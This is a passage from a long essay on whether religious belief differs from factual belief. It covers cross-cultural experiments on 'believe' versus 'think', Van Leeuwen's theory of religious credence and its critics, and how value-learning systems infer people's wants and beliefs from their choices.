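In the last experiment, 69 people read pairs of short stories, one religious and one factual, that ended with the same claim. In one pair, Terry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her church, the Church of Christ Scientist, teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Kerry refuses it because she has tried it many times and it never worked. Each refuses because she "_____ that aspirin was not a cure". People filled the blank with "believe" 74% of the time after the religious stories and 38% of the time after the factual ones.

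The gap was therefore 36 percentage points when the claims were the same, compared with 71 when they were different. The two experiments used different people and different sentences, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the subject of a claim explains a good part of the original gap. In this pair, the rest might be due to religion, or to Terry taking someone's word for it while Kerry has found out for herself.

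### Five countries

*To Believe Is Not to Think* describes similar experiments in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Most participants were Christian in Ghana and Vanuatu, Buddhist in Thailand and religiously unaffiliated in China, while the Americans were mainly Christian or unaffiliated. In the first experiment, 344 people chose between two verbs to complete 25 sentences. In the second, 388 people completed the same sentences in their own words. In the third, 328 people read pairs of stories that ended with the same claim. Kerry now refuses aspirin because her medical school teaches that drinking water cures a headache, so both women rely on what an institution taught them.

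The table shows how much more people used "believe", or its local equivalent, for religious sentences or stories than for matter-of-fact ones. The numbers are regression coefficients, not percentages, and zero means no difference.

| Site and language | Choice of two verbs | Own words | Same claim, different story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (English) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Thailand (Thai) | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
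| China (Mandarin) | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu (Bislama) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Ghana (Fante) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the last one for Ghana, and the last one for Vanuatu was barely significant (p = 0.049). As in the American experiments, the differences mostly shrank when the claim stayed the same.

In Ghana and Vanuatu, where the participants were most devoutly Christian, they used "believe" more for Christian claims than for Buddhist ones. This suggests that people weren't using the word just to distance themselves from other people's religions. It also weakens the worry about "know", since a devout Christian has no reason to avoid saying that someone knows that Christ died for human sins.

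The rural Ghanaians are the exception, and Van Leeuwen and his colleagues suggest this may be because people who talk about the supernatural every day hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way. This would fit Van Leeuwen's view that researchers have to find out which attitude each community takes. But the Ghanaian participants also answered aloud, because people rarely write Fante, while everyone else used pen and paper. A small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates did seem to find the difference, so the exception may be due to the task or the village rather than to something about Ghana in general.

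### Does "belief" translate?

Anthropologists have long doubted that the English word "belief" names something people everywhere recognise. Rodney Needham thought the concept was peculiar to certain cultures and too incoherent to describe anyone's inner life. Donald Lopez argued that scholars treat belief as central to religion because it is central to Christianity. Christina Toren warned that anthropologists may call something a belief when the people they study would say they know it.

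Van Leeuwen and his colleagues chose each pair of verbs with the help of native speakers and anthropologists. They predicted that people would use the pairs in parallel ways, but didn't expect an exact match with the English pair. The results from Thailand and China are fairly good evidence for this prediction, since neither language is related to English and few of the participants there were Christian. The results from Vanuatu add less, because Bislama is a creole based on English and most people who speak it there are Christian. They may have inherited the distinction along with the two verbs, *ting* and *bilif*.

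Two verbs may follow the same pattern for different reasons. The Mandarin verb *xiāngxìn*, for example, can also mean to trust a person. If Chinese speakers prefer it for religious claims because believers are trusting a teacher or a text, this would fit Levy's theory that religious belief is ordinary belief that people take on trust. The aspirin stories partly address this possibility, because Kerry also trusts her teachers. But people may think that followers trust a church in a more personal way than students trust a medical school.

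The philosopher Mikel Burley, in *Is There Such a Thing as Religious Belief?*, thinks some of the general doubts about belief are misplaced, because we can learn little about what a concept applies to from where it comes from. We can see from a dog's behaviour that it believes its master is at the door, though the dog has no concept of belief. So people can have beliefs even if their language has no word for them. This seems right, but it also means the verbs in a language are an uncertain guide to its speakers' minds. A community with only one verb for religious and factual belief might still have two attitudes.

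Burley also notices that Van Leeuwen's terms are nearly the reverse of ordinary usage in these experiments. People tend to say "believes" for the attitude he calls credence, and "thinks" for what he calls factual belief.

### Loyal friends and alien enthusiasts

Adam's childhood friend John has come home after ten years with a charity, and Adam hears a rumour that John left because he had been stealing from it. In one version of the story, Adam has trouble accepting the rumour because it doesn't fit with what he knows about John, but he would accept it given strong evidence. In another, he has trouble accepting it because he wants to be a loyal friend, and he would resist even strong evidence. In both, he holds that John didn't steal the money.

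Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, used this story in the first of three studies, which involved 1,843 American adults altogether. The other stories in the first study were about religious faith, a teacher's moral commitment to seeing potential in her students, and a person's wish to be true to herself. Each story had a version in which the character cared most about the truth and one in which something else mattered more. Each of 383 people read one version and answered these questions:

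- Is it more natural to say that the character "thinks" or "believes" the claim?
- Is it natural to describe the belief as a probability, or does the character simply believe the claim?
- Did the character decide *to* believe the claim, or decide *whether* to believe it?

The last question is whether the character started from a conclusion. Someone who decides whether to believe a rumour might look into it with an open mind, while someone who decides to believe that a friend is innocent has already chosen the answer.

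When something other than truth mattered most, the odds that people chose "believes" were about 2.4 times as high. The odds were about 1.7 times as high that they said the character simply believed the claim, and about 2.7 times as high that they said the character had decided to believe it. Participants' ratings of how certain the character was didn't differ significantly between the two versions, so a difference in certainty is unlikely to explain these results.

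In the second study, more than 700 people learned how two characters had expressed a belief and guessed what mattered to them. This reversed the earlier task, in which people learned what mattered to a character and chose a verb. The characters, Alex and Blaine, tell a survey company that they agree about something, for example that there is alien life on Earth. In one version, Alex says "I believe" and Blaine says "I think". In another, Alex just states the claim, while Blaine gives it a 98% chance. In the last, Alex decided to believe it and Blaine decided whether to believe it. On a scale from −3 (definitely Alex) to 3 (definitely Blaine), participants rated which of the two would change their mind if the evidence went against them, had followed the evidence, and cared more about accuracy than about values such as loyalty or faith.

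Participants leaned towards Blaine on every question. When only the verbs differed, the averages were about 1.5 for changing one's mind, 0.8 for following the evidence and 0.4 for caring about accuracy. Participants apparently took "think" as a sign that Blaine was open to persuasion, but inferred much less from it about Blaine's values.

The design may exaggerate these differences. The questions stated that one of the two would change their mind and the other would resist, so participants had to look for a difference between them, and the only one available was how Alex and Blaine had phrased their answers. Some of the wording also nearly gives away the answer, since a person who says "98%" has already admitted that they might be wrong.

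Certainty is a bigger problem here than in the first study, because participants thought Alex was more certain than Blaine in every version. Vesga and colleagues tried to adjust for this, but they ran their tests on ratings predicted by a statistical model rather than the ones participants gave. Predicted ratings vary less than real ones, so the results look more precise than they are.

In the third study, another 700 or so people read about Alex and Blaine and guessed which of them had later taken a particular action. Some read about an action that succeeds only if the belief is true, such as anonymously giving $1,000 to scientists who study how to combat threats from alien life. Others read about a symbolic action, which can send its message even if the belief is false, such as becoming a spokesperson for a group of alien enthusiasts. Ratings for actions like the donation were about 0.6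 to 0.9 points closer to Blaine than ratings for the symbolic actions. This difference remained after adjusting for certainty.

But on average, participants thought Alex was more likely than Blaine to have done either kind of thing. Vesga and colleagues attribute this to Alex's apparent certainty, and calculate that without it participants would have thought Blaine more likely to have made the donation. That may be right, but participants still expected Alex to act on the belief quite generally, and especially in public. They didn't picture Alex as someone who professes a belief and then sets it aside when the truth matters, as Van Leeuwen thinks people often do with religious credences.

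### Levy's reply

Sommer admitted that his theory about where evidence lies couldn't readily explain why people use different words. Levy thinks the explanation is simple, and argues that people choose their words based on the content of a belief rather than the kind of attitude it is.

This is a good reply to the word counts and the sentence-completion tasks, because the religious and factual sentences in them made different claims. It is less convincing about the aspirin stories, in which the claim is the same. Levy could still say that the same words express different contents. Kerry means that aspirin doesn't get rid of headaches, while Terry may mean that medicine is the wrong way to deal with illness. Or participants may have noticed the church in Terry's story and picked the verb they associate with churches.

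Neither suggestion applies to Adam's case. There is no church in his story, and "John did not steal money" means the same whether Adam says it out of loyalty or because of the evidence. However, one of the other three stories was about faith, and the main results combine all four, so they don't show how large the effect was for Adam alone. The second and third studies also used the same claim for both speakers, though certainty may explain part of their results.

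So content is probably not the whole explanation, though it seems to be a large part of it. Vesga and colleagues expect that the differences would be much bigger if the contents varied too. In their first study, most people chose "believes" overall, perhaps because people tend to have feelings about a friend's innocence. The researchers suspect that more people would have chosen "thinks" for claims like "the atomic number of gold is 79".

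Levy can give up his claim about words without accepting that religious belief is a different attitude from factual belief, because two words can apply to the same kind of thing, as "weed" and "wild flower" do. People who read about Adam learned that he would resist strong evidence, and they may have chosen "believes" because it suits a conviction that someone is attached to.

### From folk psychology to psychology

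Vesga and colleagues distinguish the claim that people *attribute* more than one kind of belief to each other from the claim that people *have* more than one kind. Either could be true without the other, but they argue that the first supports the second. People attribute mental states to predict and explain what others do. If they systematically distinguish two kinds of belief, the distinction probably helps them do this, and the most obvious reason it would help is that there really are two kinds.

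This argument has some force, because people get a lot of practice at predicting each other. But they also get a lot of practice with moving objects, and they still mispredict the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Participants in these studies were quite willing to say that someone had decided to believe a claim, while most philosophers think that nobody can form a belief by deciding to. If the philosophers are right about ordinary belief, the participants were either describing a different attitude, as Van Leeuwen would say, or wrong about how belief works.

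Van Leeuwen himself warns, in *The Trinity and the Light Switch*, that two people may have different attitudes even when we say that both "believe". By the same reasoning, describing two people with different verbs doesn't show that their attitudes differ.

According to the same paper, many theorists accept that friendship, morality and group loyalty influence what people believe. On what Van Leeuwen calls the "combined influence" picture, these pressures and the evidence all feed into a single attitude, which has the same effects however it arose. He thinks instead that beliefs that serve group identity also have different effects on thought, feeling and behaviour. People's choice of verb can't settle whether the two kinds of belief differ in this way.

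Ordinary people may hold something like the combined influence picture, attributing one kind of belief to everyone but recognising that loyalty or emotion can distort it. Vesga and colleagues call this the "masked" belief hypothesis. They doubt that it is the whole story, because people often approve of such influences. In earlier research by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo, many participants thought a character should adopt the more loyal belief over the one with better evidence, and judged the loyal belief more justified. But people can approve of a bias without thinking that it produces a different state of mind. For example, we may admire a mother who refuses to think her son is a thief, and still assume that she takes his innocence to be a plain fact.

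Another possibility is that people think of loyal or religious beliefs as ordinary beliefs with something added, such as emotional commitment. Vesga and colleagues counter with a finding that children and adults are more willing to say that two people "can both be right" when they disagree about how many gods there are than when they disagree about how big germs are. If people thought religious beliefs aimed at truth like any others, their answers shouldn't differ in this way. But the questions had different contents, so the finding is open to the objection that the 2025 studies were meant to avoid. Vesga and colleagues acknowledge that their studies weren't designed to rule out either alternative.

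They also suggest that someone might believe one account of human origins and think another. In a 2018 study, one participant wrote, "I believe we were created by a God," and cited his upbringing. Another, a biologist, wrote, "I think [human origins are] based in evolutionary principle." Because these answers came from different people, they don't show that one person can believe one account and think the other.

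A better test would compare the verbs people use with how they behave. Researchers could ask religious people to describe their convictions, note which verb they choose for each, and later see which convictions they rely on when a mistake would cost them money. Another test could build on the Ghanaian result. If people's choice of verb reflects their attitude, the villagers who used *dwen* and *gye dzi* almost interchangeably in the last experiment should act on their religion more evenly across settings than the Thais or the Americans do. If they are no more consistent, the verbs are a poor guide to how people hold their beliefs, at least in Fante.

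## Devout believers, extremists and the charge of irrationality

The Ghanaian villagers who used their two verbs almost interchangeably may believe in God as matter-of-factly as in their neighbours. Van Leeuwen's theory allows for such people. But if most believers were like them, religious credence would explain much less about religion than the title *Religion as Make-Believe* suggests. Eric Schwitzgebel raised this problem in his 2024 review of the book, and said that the book gives no systematic evidence of how common either attitude is among believers.

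### How many true believers?

Schwitzgebel accepts that some people hold religious ideas as credences. He imagines someone at a Passover Seder, the ritual meal that recalls the exodus from Egypt, who says "God spared our firstborn sons" to affirm a Jewish identity. Outside the religious setting, the same person readily agrees that the story is historically false. Others are what he calls true believers. They have a single map of the world that includes God's creation, and they use it whenever it is relevant. If geology conflicts with it, they conclude that the geologists are wrong.

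Neither side has quantified its claim. Van Leeuwen writes that many people, and probably most, have a layer of religious credence on top of their factual beliefs. In *Maarten Boudry on the nature of religious beliefs* (2016), Coyne writes that he and Boudry think religious people often believe their doctrines as fact. If people held 60% of their religious ideas as credences and 40% as factual beliefs, both claims could be true.

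To estimate the real figure, researchers would first have to decide what to count. *The depth and limits of imaginative immersion in religious cognition* presents Van Leeuwen's thesis as a claim about what typically drives religious assertions, while Schwitzgebel asks about believers. But one person may factually believe that God exists and hold the story of Jonah as a credence, so it would be better to count each doctrine that each person affirms. The sample would have to include members who seldom attend, since the keenest members are the easiest to find. For each doctrine, researchers would choose a secular belief that the same person holds just as confidently, and compare how that person acts on the two beliefs, reasons from them and responds to evidence against them. The share of doctrines that people treat like the matched secular beliefs would be a rough estimate of how much religious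 belief is factual, but only in the community sampled.

Matching for confidence matters because of another of Schwitzgebel's objections. A member of the Vineyard church called a shock from a coffeemaker a demonic attack in religious settings, but described it in ordinary terms elsewhere and repaired the machine. People who pray for healing usually see a doctor too. Van Leeuwen treats such behaviour as a sign of credence, but Schwitzgebel replies that we should expect it from someone who is about 75% confident. A father who is 75% sure that prayer will cure his daughter thinks there is a one in four chance that it won't, which is ample reason to call a doctor.

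This explains the doctor well. It is less clear that it explains the coffeemaker, because a person who is 75% confident at a prayer meeting should be about as confident in the kitchen. But people also adapt what they say to their listeners, and few would mention demons to someone selling spare parts.

Researchers can't measure confidence just by asking people how strongly they believe something, because the answers may reflect how much the belief matters to who they are. Van Leeuwen (2022) calls this identity centrality in *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*.

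The survey might also find no clear division to measure. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of people's larger convictions fall between factual belief and credence. For example, a father who thinks his teenage daughter has a great eye for fashion may ignore some contrary evidence and partly choose to be convinced. Van Leeuwen himself gave a talk in 2020 on why political beliefs are intermediate between the two attitudes. If religious beliefs are usually also intermediate, the proportion of true believers will depend mostly on where researchers draw the line.

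### The pressure to be consistent

Someone can comfortably believe that the Earth is billions of years old while imagining that it is young. Schwitzgebel, developing an objection by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, argues that religious people are usually less comfortable when Genesis conflicts with geology. They tend to reject the science, read Genesis as a myth or become unsure. Few seem to hold that the Earth is literally both old and young. If religious credence and factual belief were as separate as imagining and believing, it would be hard to see why people try to reconcile them.

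Schwitzgebel offers this as a conjecture about what most believers do, and nobody has counted how many do it. The fact that people feel a conflict also isn't enough to support the argument, because different kinds of attitude can conflict. A woman who intends to catch the noon train but believes it isn't running has to give up either the intention or the belief. But Van Leeuwen likens credence to imagining, which normally doesn't put pressure on people to resolve such conflicts, so he still has to explain where the pressure comes from.

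Van Leeuwen could answer this with his view that people seldom notice that their credences aren't factual beliefs. Someone who mistakes her credence for a factual belief will naturally think it has to fit with geology. If so, people who come to see the difference should feel less pressure to make the two fit. But he suspects that they might also lose the credence, because they would realise that something at the core of their identity was optional.

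### Dying for a doctrine

Religious people have died for their doctrines, which seems to show that they fully believe them. Coyne made this argument in *Tonia Lombrozo at NPR* (2014), asking whether martyrs could be dying for a fictional paradise.

Van Leeuwen already had an answer, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If he had to choose between dying and denying that leaves grow on plants, he would deny it at once. Nobody gives up their life for an ordinary factual belief, so people who would rather die than deny a doctrine must hold a different attitude towards it.

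The example is badly chosen, because nothing depends on whether he says that leaves grow on plants. Suppose the secret police order a woman to sign a statement that her colleague planted a bomb. She knows he was at home that night, because she was there too. She may refuse to sign, and die for it, because of what the lie would do to him, even though her belief about where he was is as ordinary as any belief about leaves.

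A Christian can have a similar reason. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus warns that he will disown anyone who disowns him. Someone who factually believed this, and wanted to be with Jesus after death, would have an excellent reason not to disown him. Davidson's account of belief and desire explains that decision as well as it explains an ordinary action like going to the fridge.

Van Leeuwen's own example of a fanatic makes the problem worse. Van Leeuwen (2015) writes in *Between Fakers and Fanatics* that Joan of Arc seems to have had the same factual belief in the voices she heard as in the voice of her baker. In May 1431, threatened with burning, she signed a statement renouncing the voices. Within days she took it back, saying that the saints had reproached her for betraying them to save her life, and she was burned at the stake. If Van Leeuwen is right about her attitude, she died for a factual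 belief, though she would hardly have done so if she hadn't thought the voices spoke for God.

So a willingness to die doesn't show whether a person has a special attitude or a factual belief, and Coyne's argument requires it to show factual belief. Soldiers die for their comrades without expecting paradise, and a martyr could die out of loyalty to her church while holding its doctrines as credences. Identity centrality probably predicts such sacrifices better than confidence does, since most of us are completely sure of facts about leaves that we don't care about. But a factual belief can also be central to someone's identity, as a man may build his life around the fact that a particular child is his son.

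A more revealing case would be a martyr who believed she could lie about her faith without angering God. Shia Islam has a teaching called taqiyya, which permits people to conceal their faith when their lives are in danger. If someone who accepted this still chose death, when nobody but her interrogator was ever likely to hear of it, fear of God's anger would not explain her choice. She might be treating her faith as sacred, as Van Leeuwen would expect, but she might also just hate to lie.

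Van Leeuwen also cites observations that religious people facing death are at least as frightened as atheists. He takes this to suggest that they still factually believe death is final. But Hume's man in the cage is frightened even though he knows he is safe, and many Christians who expect to survive death also expect to be judged.

### When faith applies everywhere

Some believers try to act on their faith all day. The philosopher Ken Taylor, drawing on Kierkegaard, objected that this is what being a real Christian means, and that Van Leeuwen had described people who leave their religion behind six days a week. In *Working for Faith*, Van Leeuwen replied that Taylor had pointed to a difference between the two attitudes, because faith is demanding and everyday factual beliefs aren't. That may be true of the effort to keep believing. But much of what Christianity demands is a different kind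 of effort, such as forgiving people, and someone who found that difficult could still be quite sure that God wanted it.

Van Leeuwen calls a person's faith an "extremist credence" if it guides her in every setting, supplies background for much of her other thinking, and is held with reverence, but still doesn't yield to evidence. He regards this as an extreme that people approach and perhaps never fully reach. He thinks the term describes the September 11 hijackers more accurately than "factual belief" does, because their attitudes weren't vulnerable to evidence.

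It is hard to know whether the hijackers held an ordinary belief about paradise or an extremist credence. Nobody can inspect paradise, so an ordinary belief about it could last just as long. Their actions show how widely the idea guided them, but not whether they would have given it up if they had met evidence against it.

The definition also doesn't require violence. It applies equally to a hijacker and to a nun who sees Christ in every patient, arranges her whole life around this and would never reconsider it. Van Leeuwen calls extremist credence vicious because of how it works, not because its content is false, so he seems committed to calling the nun's attitude vicious too. He could answer that her attitude is dangerous even when it does good, because if her superiors taught her something cruel, no evidence about its effects would stop her.

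Such people can also be described in terms of "double coding", Bialecki's term for the Vineyard members' habit of switching between religious and secular descriptions. Van Leeuwen's "Double Coding and the Plurality of 'Belief'", listed on PhilPapers, answers seven commentaries on his book in the journal *Religion, Brain & Behavior*, including one by Luhrmann and one that Boudry co-wrote. A person who can describe one event in two ways might also be able to hold one idea in two ways. A Muslim might factually believe that Muhammad fled to Medina in 622, as a historian does, and also have a religious credence that he did.

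This would be easiest to detect with a testable claim. Suppose a woman says that water from the spring in her parish cures fevers, and then accepts the results of a careful trial in which it had no effect.

| How she holds the idea | Before the trial | After she accepts the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual belief | Gives the water to her feverish son | Stops using it and stops saying that it cures fevers |
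| Religious credence | Drinks it on the saint's day, but gives her son medicine | Carries on as before |
| Both | Gives it to her son and reveres it | Gives him medicine, but still honours the spring and says that it heals |
| Extremist credence | Gives it to her son and reveres it | Carries on as before |

The last two women are indistinguishable until the trial, so we can't tell which description fits people by observing how devoutly they live. A critic could also explain the third woman's response without positing a second attitude. Perhaps she now believes that the water heals the soul, and has changed the content of her belief while keeping the words. With four descriptions available, a theorist can find one that fits almost any believer after seeing how they respond. The distinction is therefore useful only if researchers predict which pattern a person will show before they give her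 the results.

### Balance and Immunity

If credence resembles imagining, it isn't obvious that anyone should criticise a believer for lacking evidence, since nobody criticises a novelist for it. Van Leeuwen proposed two principles about this at the end of his 2014 paper.

Under the Principle of Balance, the more widely an attitude guides action and supplies background for other thinking, the more vulnerable to evidence it should be. An attitude that does either of these things widely without being vulnerable to evidence is "perverse". Under the Principle of Immunity, nobody can fault an attitude for lacking evidence if it guides behaviour only in its appropriate setting and doesn't govern other attitudes. Van Leeuwen admits he hasn't explained what "balanced" and "appropriate" mean.

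A woman might go to church on Sunday, recite the creed, sing, feel better for it, and not think about God again until the following Sunday. Immunity protects her from the charge of irrationality. Her minister would probably object that she is wrong to set her faith aside between services. Van Leeuwen can reply that the minister is applying a religious standard, while his own theory describes a mind that works well. Still, it is odd for a theory of religious belief that the believers who most clearly meet its standard are the ones their own churches most often complain about.

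Her credence may also affect other people. If she tells her six-year-old daughter that Jesus walked on water, the girl may believe it in the same way she believes that whales are mammals. The principles concern how an attitude works within one person, so they don't cover a credence that leads someone else to form a factual belief.

A father whose church teaches that prayer heals might refuse to give his diabetic daughter insulin. If he infers from a credence that she doesn't need the drug, the credence governs his other thinking, so Immunity doesn't cover it. The credence also violates Balance, because it guides a medical decision but doesn't respond to evidence.

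But the father may have a factual belief that prayer will cure his daughter, because people he trusts have told him so and he has seen others recover. He then doesn't violate Balance until he meets contrary evidence, and by the time he notices that she is getting worse, it may be too late. He is still at fault, since a parent with so much at stake should have checked. A father who relied on a worthless herbal remedy would be at fault for the same reason. Neither principle takes the stakes into account, though they seem to matter more here than the kind of attitude he has.

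The hardest case for the principles is a father who agrees that his child may die without treatment but refuses it because he thinks God forbids it. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on similar grounds. The father's credence doesn't distort his view of the medical facts. Van Leeuwen lists facing death and inexplicable illness among the situations that activate religious credences, so a sickroom can be a religious setting. Immunity therefore protects the father unless the word "appropriate" excludes his case. Most people would agree that a sickroom is an appropriate place to pray but a terrible place to refuse treatment. Their reason would be that a child might die, which has nothing to do with how the father's attitude works.

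### Can a credence be irrational?

The philosopher Helen De Cruz, in her 2024 commentary on the book, asked whether anyone can judge a religious credence rational or irrational. Her example was climate change. Some evangelical Christians in the United States have opposed even solar panels on church roofs, and some welcome a climate catastrophe as a sign that Christ is about to return. It seems wrong to exempt such an attitude from rational criticism just because it isn't a factual belief.

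Van Leeuwen replied that religious people are generally rational, but that their credences are typically "p-irrational", meaning irrational for the sake of belonging.

Van Leeuwen answers De Cruz's question with a yes, but by "irrational" he means only that the attitude is disconnected from evidence and from calculations of benefit. The man who drinks the potion in Parfit's story is disconnected from both, and we admire him for it because he probably saves his children. So calling a credence p-irrational describes how it works and leaves open whether a person ought to have it. This is also why the reply can be consistent with Immunity, under which the once-a-week churchgoer doesn't need evidence.

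Balance does criticise De Cruz's evangelicals, because their credence influences what they do about energy but doesn't respond to climate science. Their case also differs from Parfit's, in which the man takes the potion to protect his own family. Someone who opposes solar panels to fit in with her congregation gains a sense of belonging, while much of the harm falls on strangers.

Parfit's man also knows what he is drinking, whereas Van Leeuwen allows that religious people's purpose may be unconscious, even though he says they have deliberately embraced their departures from reason. In 2016, he wrote that religious people are typically irrational in not knowing what attitude they have. Both claims could be true of a convert who joins a church for the company and gradually forgets why. They fit less well with someone who grew up in the church and never chose to join.

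Levy would say that the father who refuses insulin for his child has had the bad luck to trust unreliable people. (On the hinge view, his faith might not need evidence.) Levy's and Van Leeuwen's accounts suggest different ways to save the child. If Levy is right, it should help if the father learns that his pastor has been wrong about healing before, or hears the medical facts from someone he trusts as much. If Van Leeuwen is right, that may do little by itself, and it would help more if members of his congregation who give their own children medicine told him that he would still be one of them if he gave his child insulin.

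## What a value learner would need to represent

The father who refuses insulin for his daughter may want her to live and be mistaken about how to save her, or he may want above all to obey God. Anyone who wants to help him has to work out both what he wants and what he believes. Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they build a value learner, a system that infers what people want from their choices, statements or judgements. What the system infers depends on what it assumes people believe, so it may matter whether it can represent more than one kind of belief.

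### Inferring wants from choices

Most value learners assume that the better an action looks to a person, the more likely she is to choose it. The usual formula is:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(a))

P(a) is the probability that she chooses action a, and ∝ means "is proportional to". EU(a) is the action's expected utility, which is the average value to her of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. β measures how consistently she picks the option that looks best to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she becomes almost certain to pick that option.

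With two options, the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks the first equals β times the difference in expected utility. When β is 1, she gives to charity 73% of the time if giving looks one unit better to her than keeping the money, and 95% of the time if it looks three units better.

The formula is a quantitative version of the old idea that belief and desire together explain action. A value learner uses it to work backwards from the choices it has observed. It tries many combinations of beliefs and utilities, calculates how probable each one makes those choices, and favours the combinations that make them probable.

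*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula separately. Economists suppose that people always take the best option, and that their choices look random only because an observer can't see all their reasons. Machine-learning researchers usually treat the choosing itself as random. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team inferred travellers' preferences about things like traffic, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

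People often have false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for this. In one example, Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her. But if a noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The learner evaluates both explanations and infers different preferences from each.

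It can also infer that someone prefers a place she rarely chooses. Given a person who ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one, it put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%, because it allowed for temptation. Evans and his colleagues also asked people to explain behaviour like Beth's, and their explanations covered much the same range as the model's. So a learner can infer beliefs and wants together, provided that someone has first specified which mistakes people make.

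### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a value learner can infer if nobody tells it how a person's wants lead to her actions. They called whatever turns wants into actions, including all her biases, a "planner". They proved that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. If a woman saves for years to buy a boat, she may want the boat and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want above all not to have a boat and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

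Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. The explanation that reverses both the woman's wants and her competence is about as simple as the sensible one, and it is even simpler to say that she wants nothing and just does what she does. Watching her in more situations doesn't help either, since her planner could be just as strange there. A value learner therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

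Even if a learner assumes that people choose rationally, it can't infer their wants, beliefs and patience all at once from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust calculate that watching someone choose between two actions in two situations gives the learner two numbers, but explaining those choices involves 11 unknowns.

To infer what people want from their choices, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which a researcher can measure. But nobody can measure the probability that God is watching. Others take the wants as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, so where they choose to serve reveals what they think will work. With a religious believer, an observer knows neither the wants nor the beliefs for certain.

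It also helps a value learner to observe people in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different results. The call to prayer does not create such a difference for a shopkeeper in Marrakech, because a 60-dirham donation does as much for the charity then as it would have an hour earlier.

These gaps matter most when a learner has to predict what an agent will do in a new situation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* and similar work concern what an agent wants, but *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concerns all of an agent's beliefs about how the world works. Behaviour only partly determines what those beliefs are, so an observer can often only list the actions the agent might take when conditions change.

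Some wrong assumptions do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that β and the utilities affect choices only through their product. If a learner thinks a person is half as consistent as she is, it will infer utilities twice as large as hers but still rank her options correctly. A mistake about what she believes is more serious, because it can make her seem to want a different outcome.

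### The shopkeeper's two rates of giving

Nobody seems to have connected this research with the debate about religious credence, so the following example is new reasoning with invented figures.

Suppose a shopkeeper gives to charity 95% of the time when he can hear the call to prayer and 45% of the time afterwards. (In the real study, each man chose only once.) His log-odds of giving fall by about 3.1, from 2.94 during the call to −0.20 after it. For simplicity, let β = 1.

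A value learner that represents only one kind of belief might divide a man's reasons for and against giving money into two parts. The secular part covers everything apart from God, including his wish to help and his wish to keep the money. The religious part is the probability he assigns to God's watching, multiplied by how much more giving matters to him if God is watching. The log-odds that he gives are the sum of the two parts.

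The learner can now explain the fall by a change in what he believes. If giving matters four units more when God is watching, and the secular pull is −0.86, then his probability that God is watching must drop from 95% to 16%. The learner can also explain the fall by a change in what he values. In that case, he is 90% sure throughout that God is watching, but the secular pull drops from −0.66 to −3.80, perhaps because the call makes him feel warmer towards the poor.

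A learner that represents two kinds of belief has another explanation. In this explanation, the secular pull is −0.20 in every setting, and the shopkeeper also has a religious credence that God is watching. The setting switches the effect of that credence on or off, so it adds 3.14 in religious settings and nothing elsewhere.

All three explanations fit both rates exactly, but this isn't evidence for any of them, since each has at least two adjustable numbers and only two facts to match. The changed-belief explanation also has more than one solution. If God's watching matters eight units instead of four, his probability needs to fall only from 95% to 56%, with a secular pull of −4.66.

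The figures rule out the explanation that he just chooses less carefully after the call, because lowering β moves his rate of giving towards 50% but can't take it below that. The real shopkeepers gave the full amount 59% of the time outside the call, so a lower β would fit their choices fairly well.

The changed probability is also hard to defend. The learner that Evans and his colleagues built revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, under which only evidence should change them. The call sounds at its appointed times whether or not God is watching, so hearing it gives the shopkeeper no evidence that he is. It seems more natural that the call brings God to mind. Suppose the shopkeeper gives 95% of the time when he is thinking of God and 24% of the time when he isn't, and that after the call he thinks of God on three occasions in ten. His overall rate is then 45%, as required.

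Two further observations, both made after the call, would help distinguish the four explanations. In one, the shopkeeper faces a choice with the same secular pull, but God's watching matters five times as much, perhaps because he has promised God to give. In the other, he faces the original choice just after reading that God sees everything.

| What the call changes | How often he does the right thing when God's watching matters five times as much | How often he gives after the reminder |
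| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely he thinks it is that God is watching | 92% | Up to 95%, if reading the sentence affects him as the call does |
| The secular pull of giving | Almost 100% | 45% |
| Whether he thinks of God | 47% | 95% |
| Whether his religious credence is switched on | 45% | 45% |

The first column of figures depends on the difference between a small probability and a switched-off attitude. A man who thinks there is a 16% chance that God is watching still has a strong reason to behave well when enough is at stake, whereas a switched-off attitude gives him no reason, however high the stakes. The learner can't use high stakes to tell a switched-off attitude from a forgotten belief, so it needs the reminder for that.

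The predictions for a changed belief and a changed secular pull are similar. A gift that he thinks God doesn't care about, such as tea for a tourist, could help distinguish them. If the secular pull of generosity in general has fallen, he should also buy less tea for tourists after the call.

A promise to God might bring God to mind, and either test might turn the shop into a religious setting. The figures in the table hold only if neither happens. The learner would also need thousands of choices of each kind to tell 45% from 47%.

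### Does it have to represent two attitudes?

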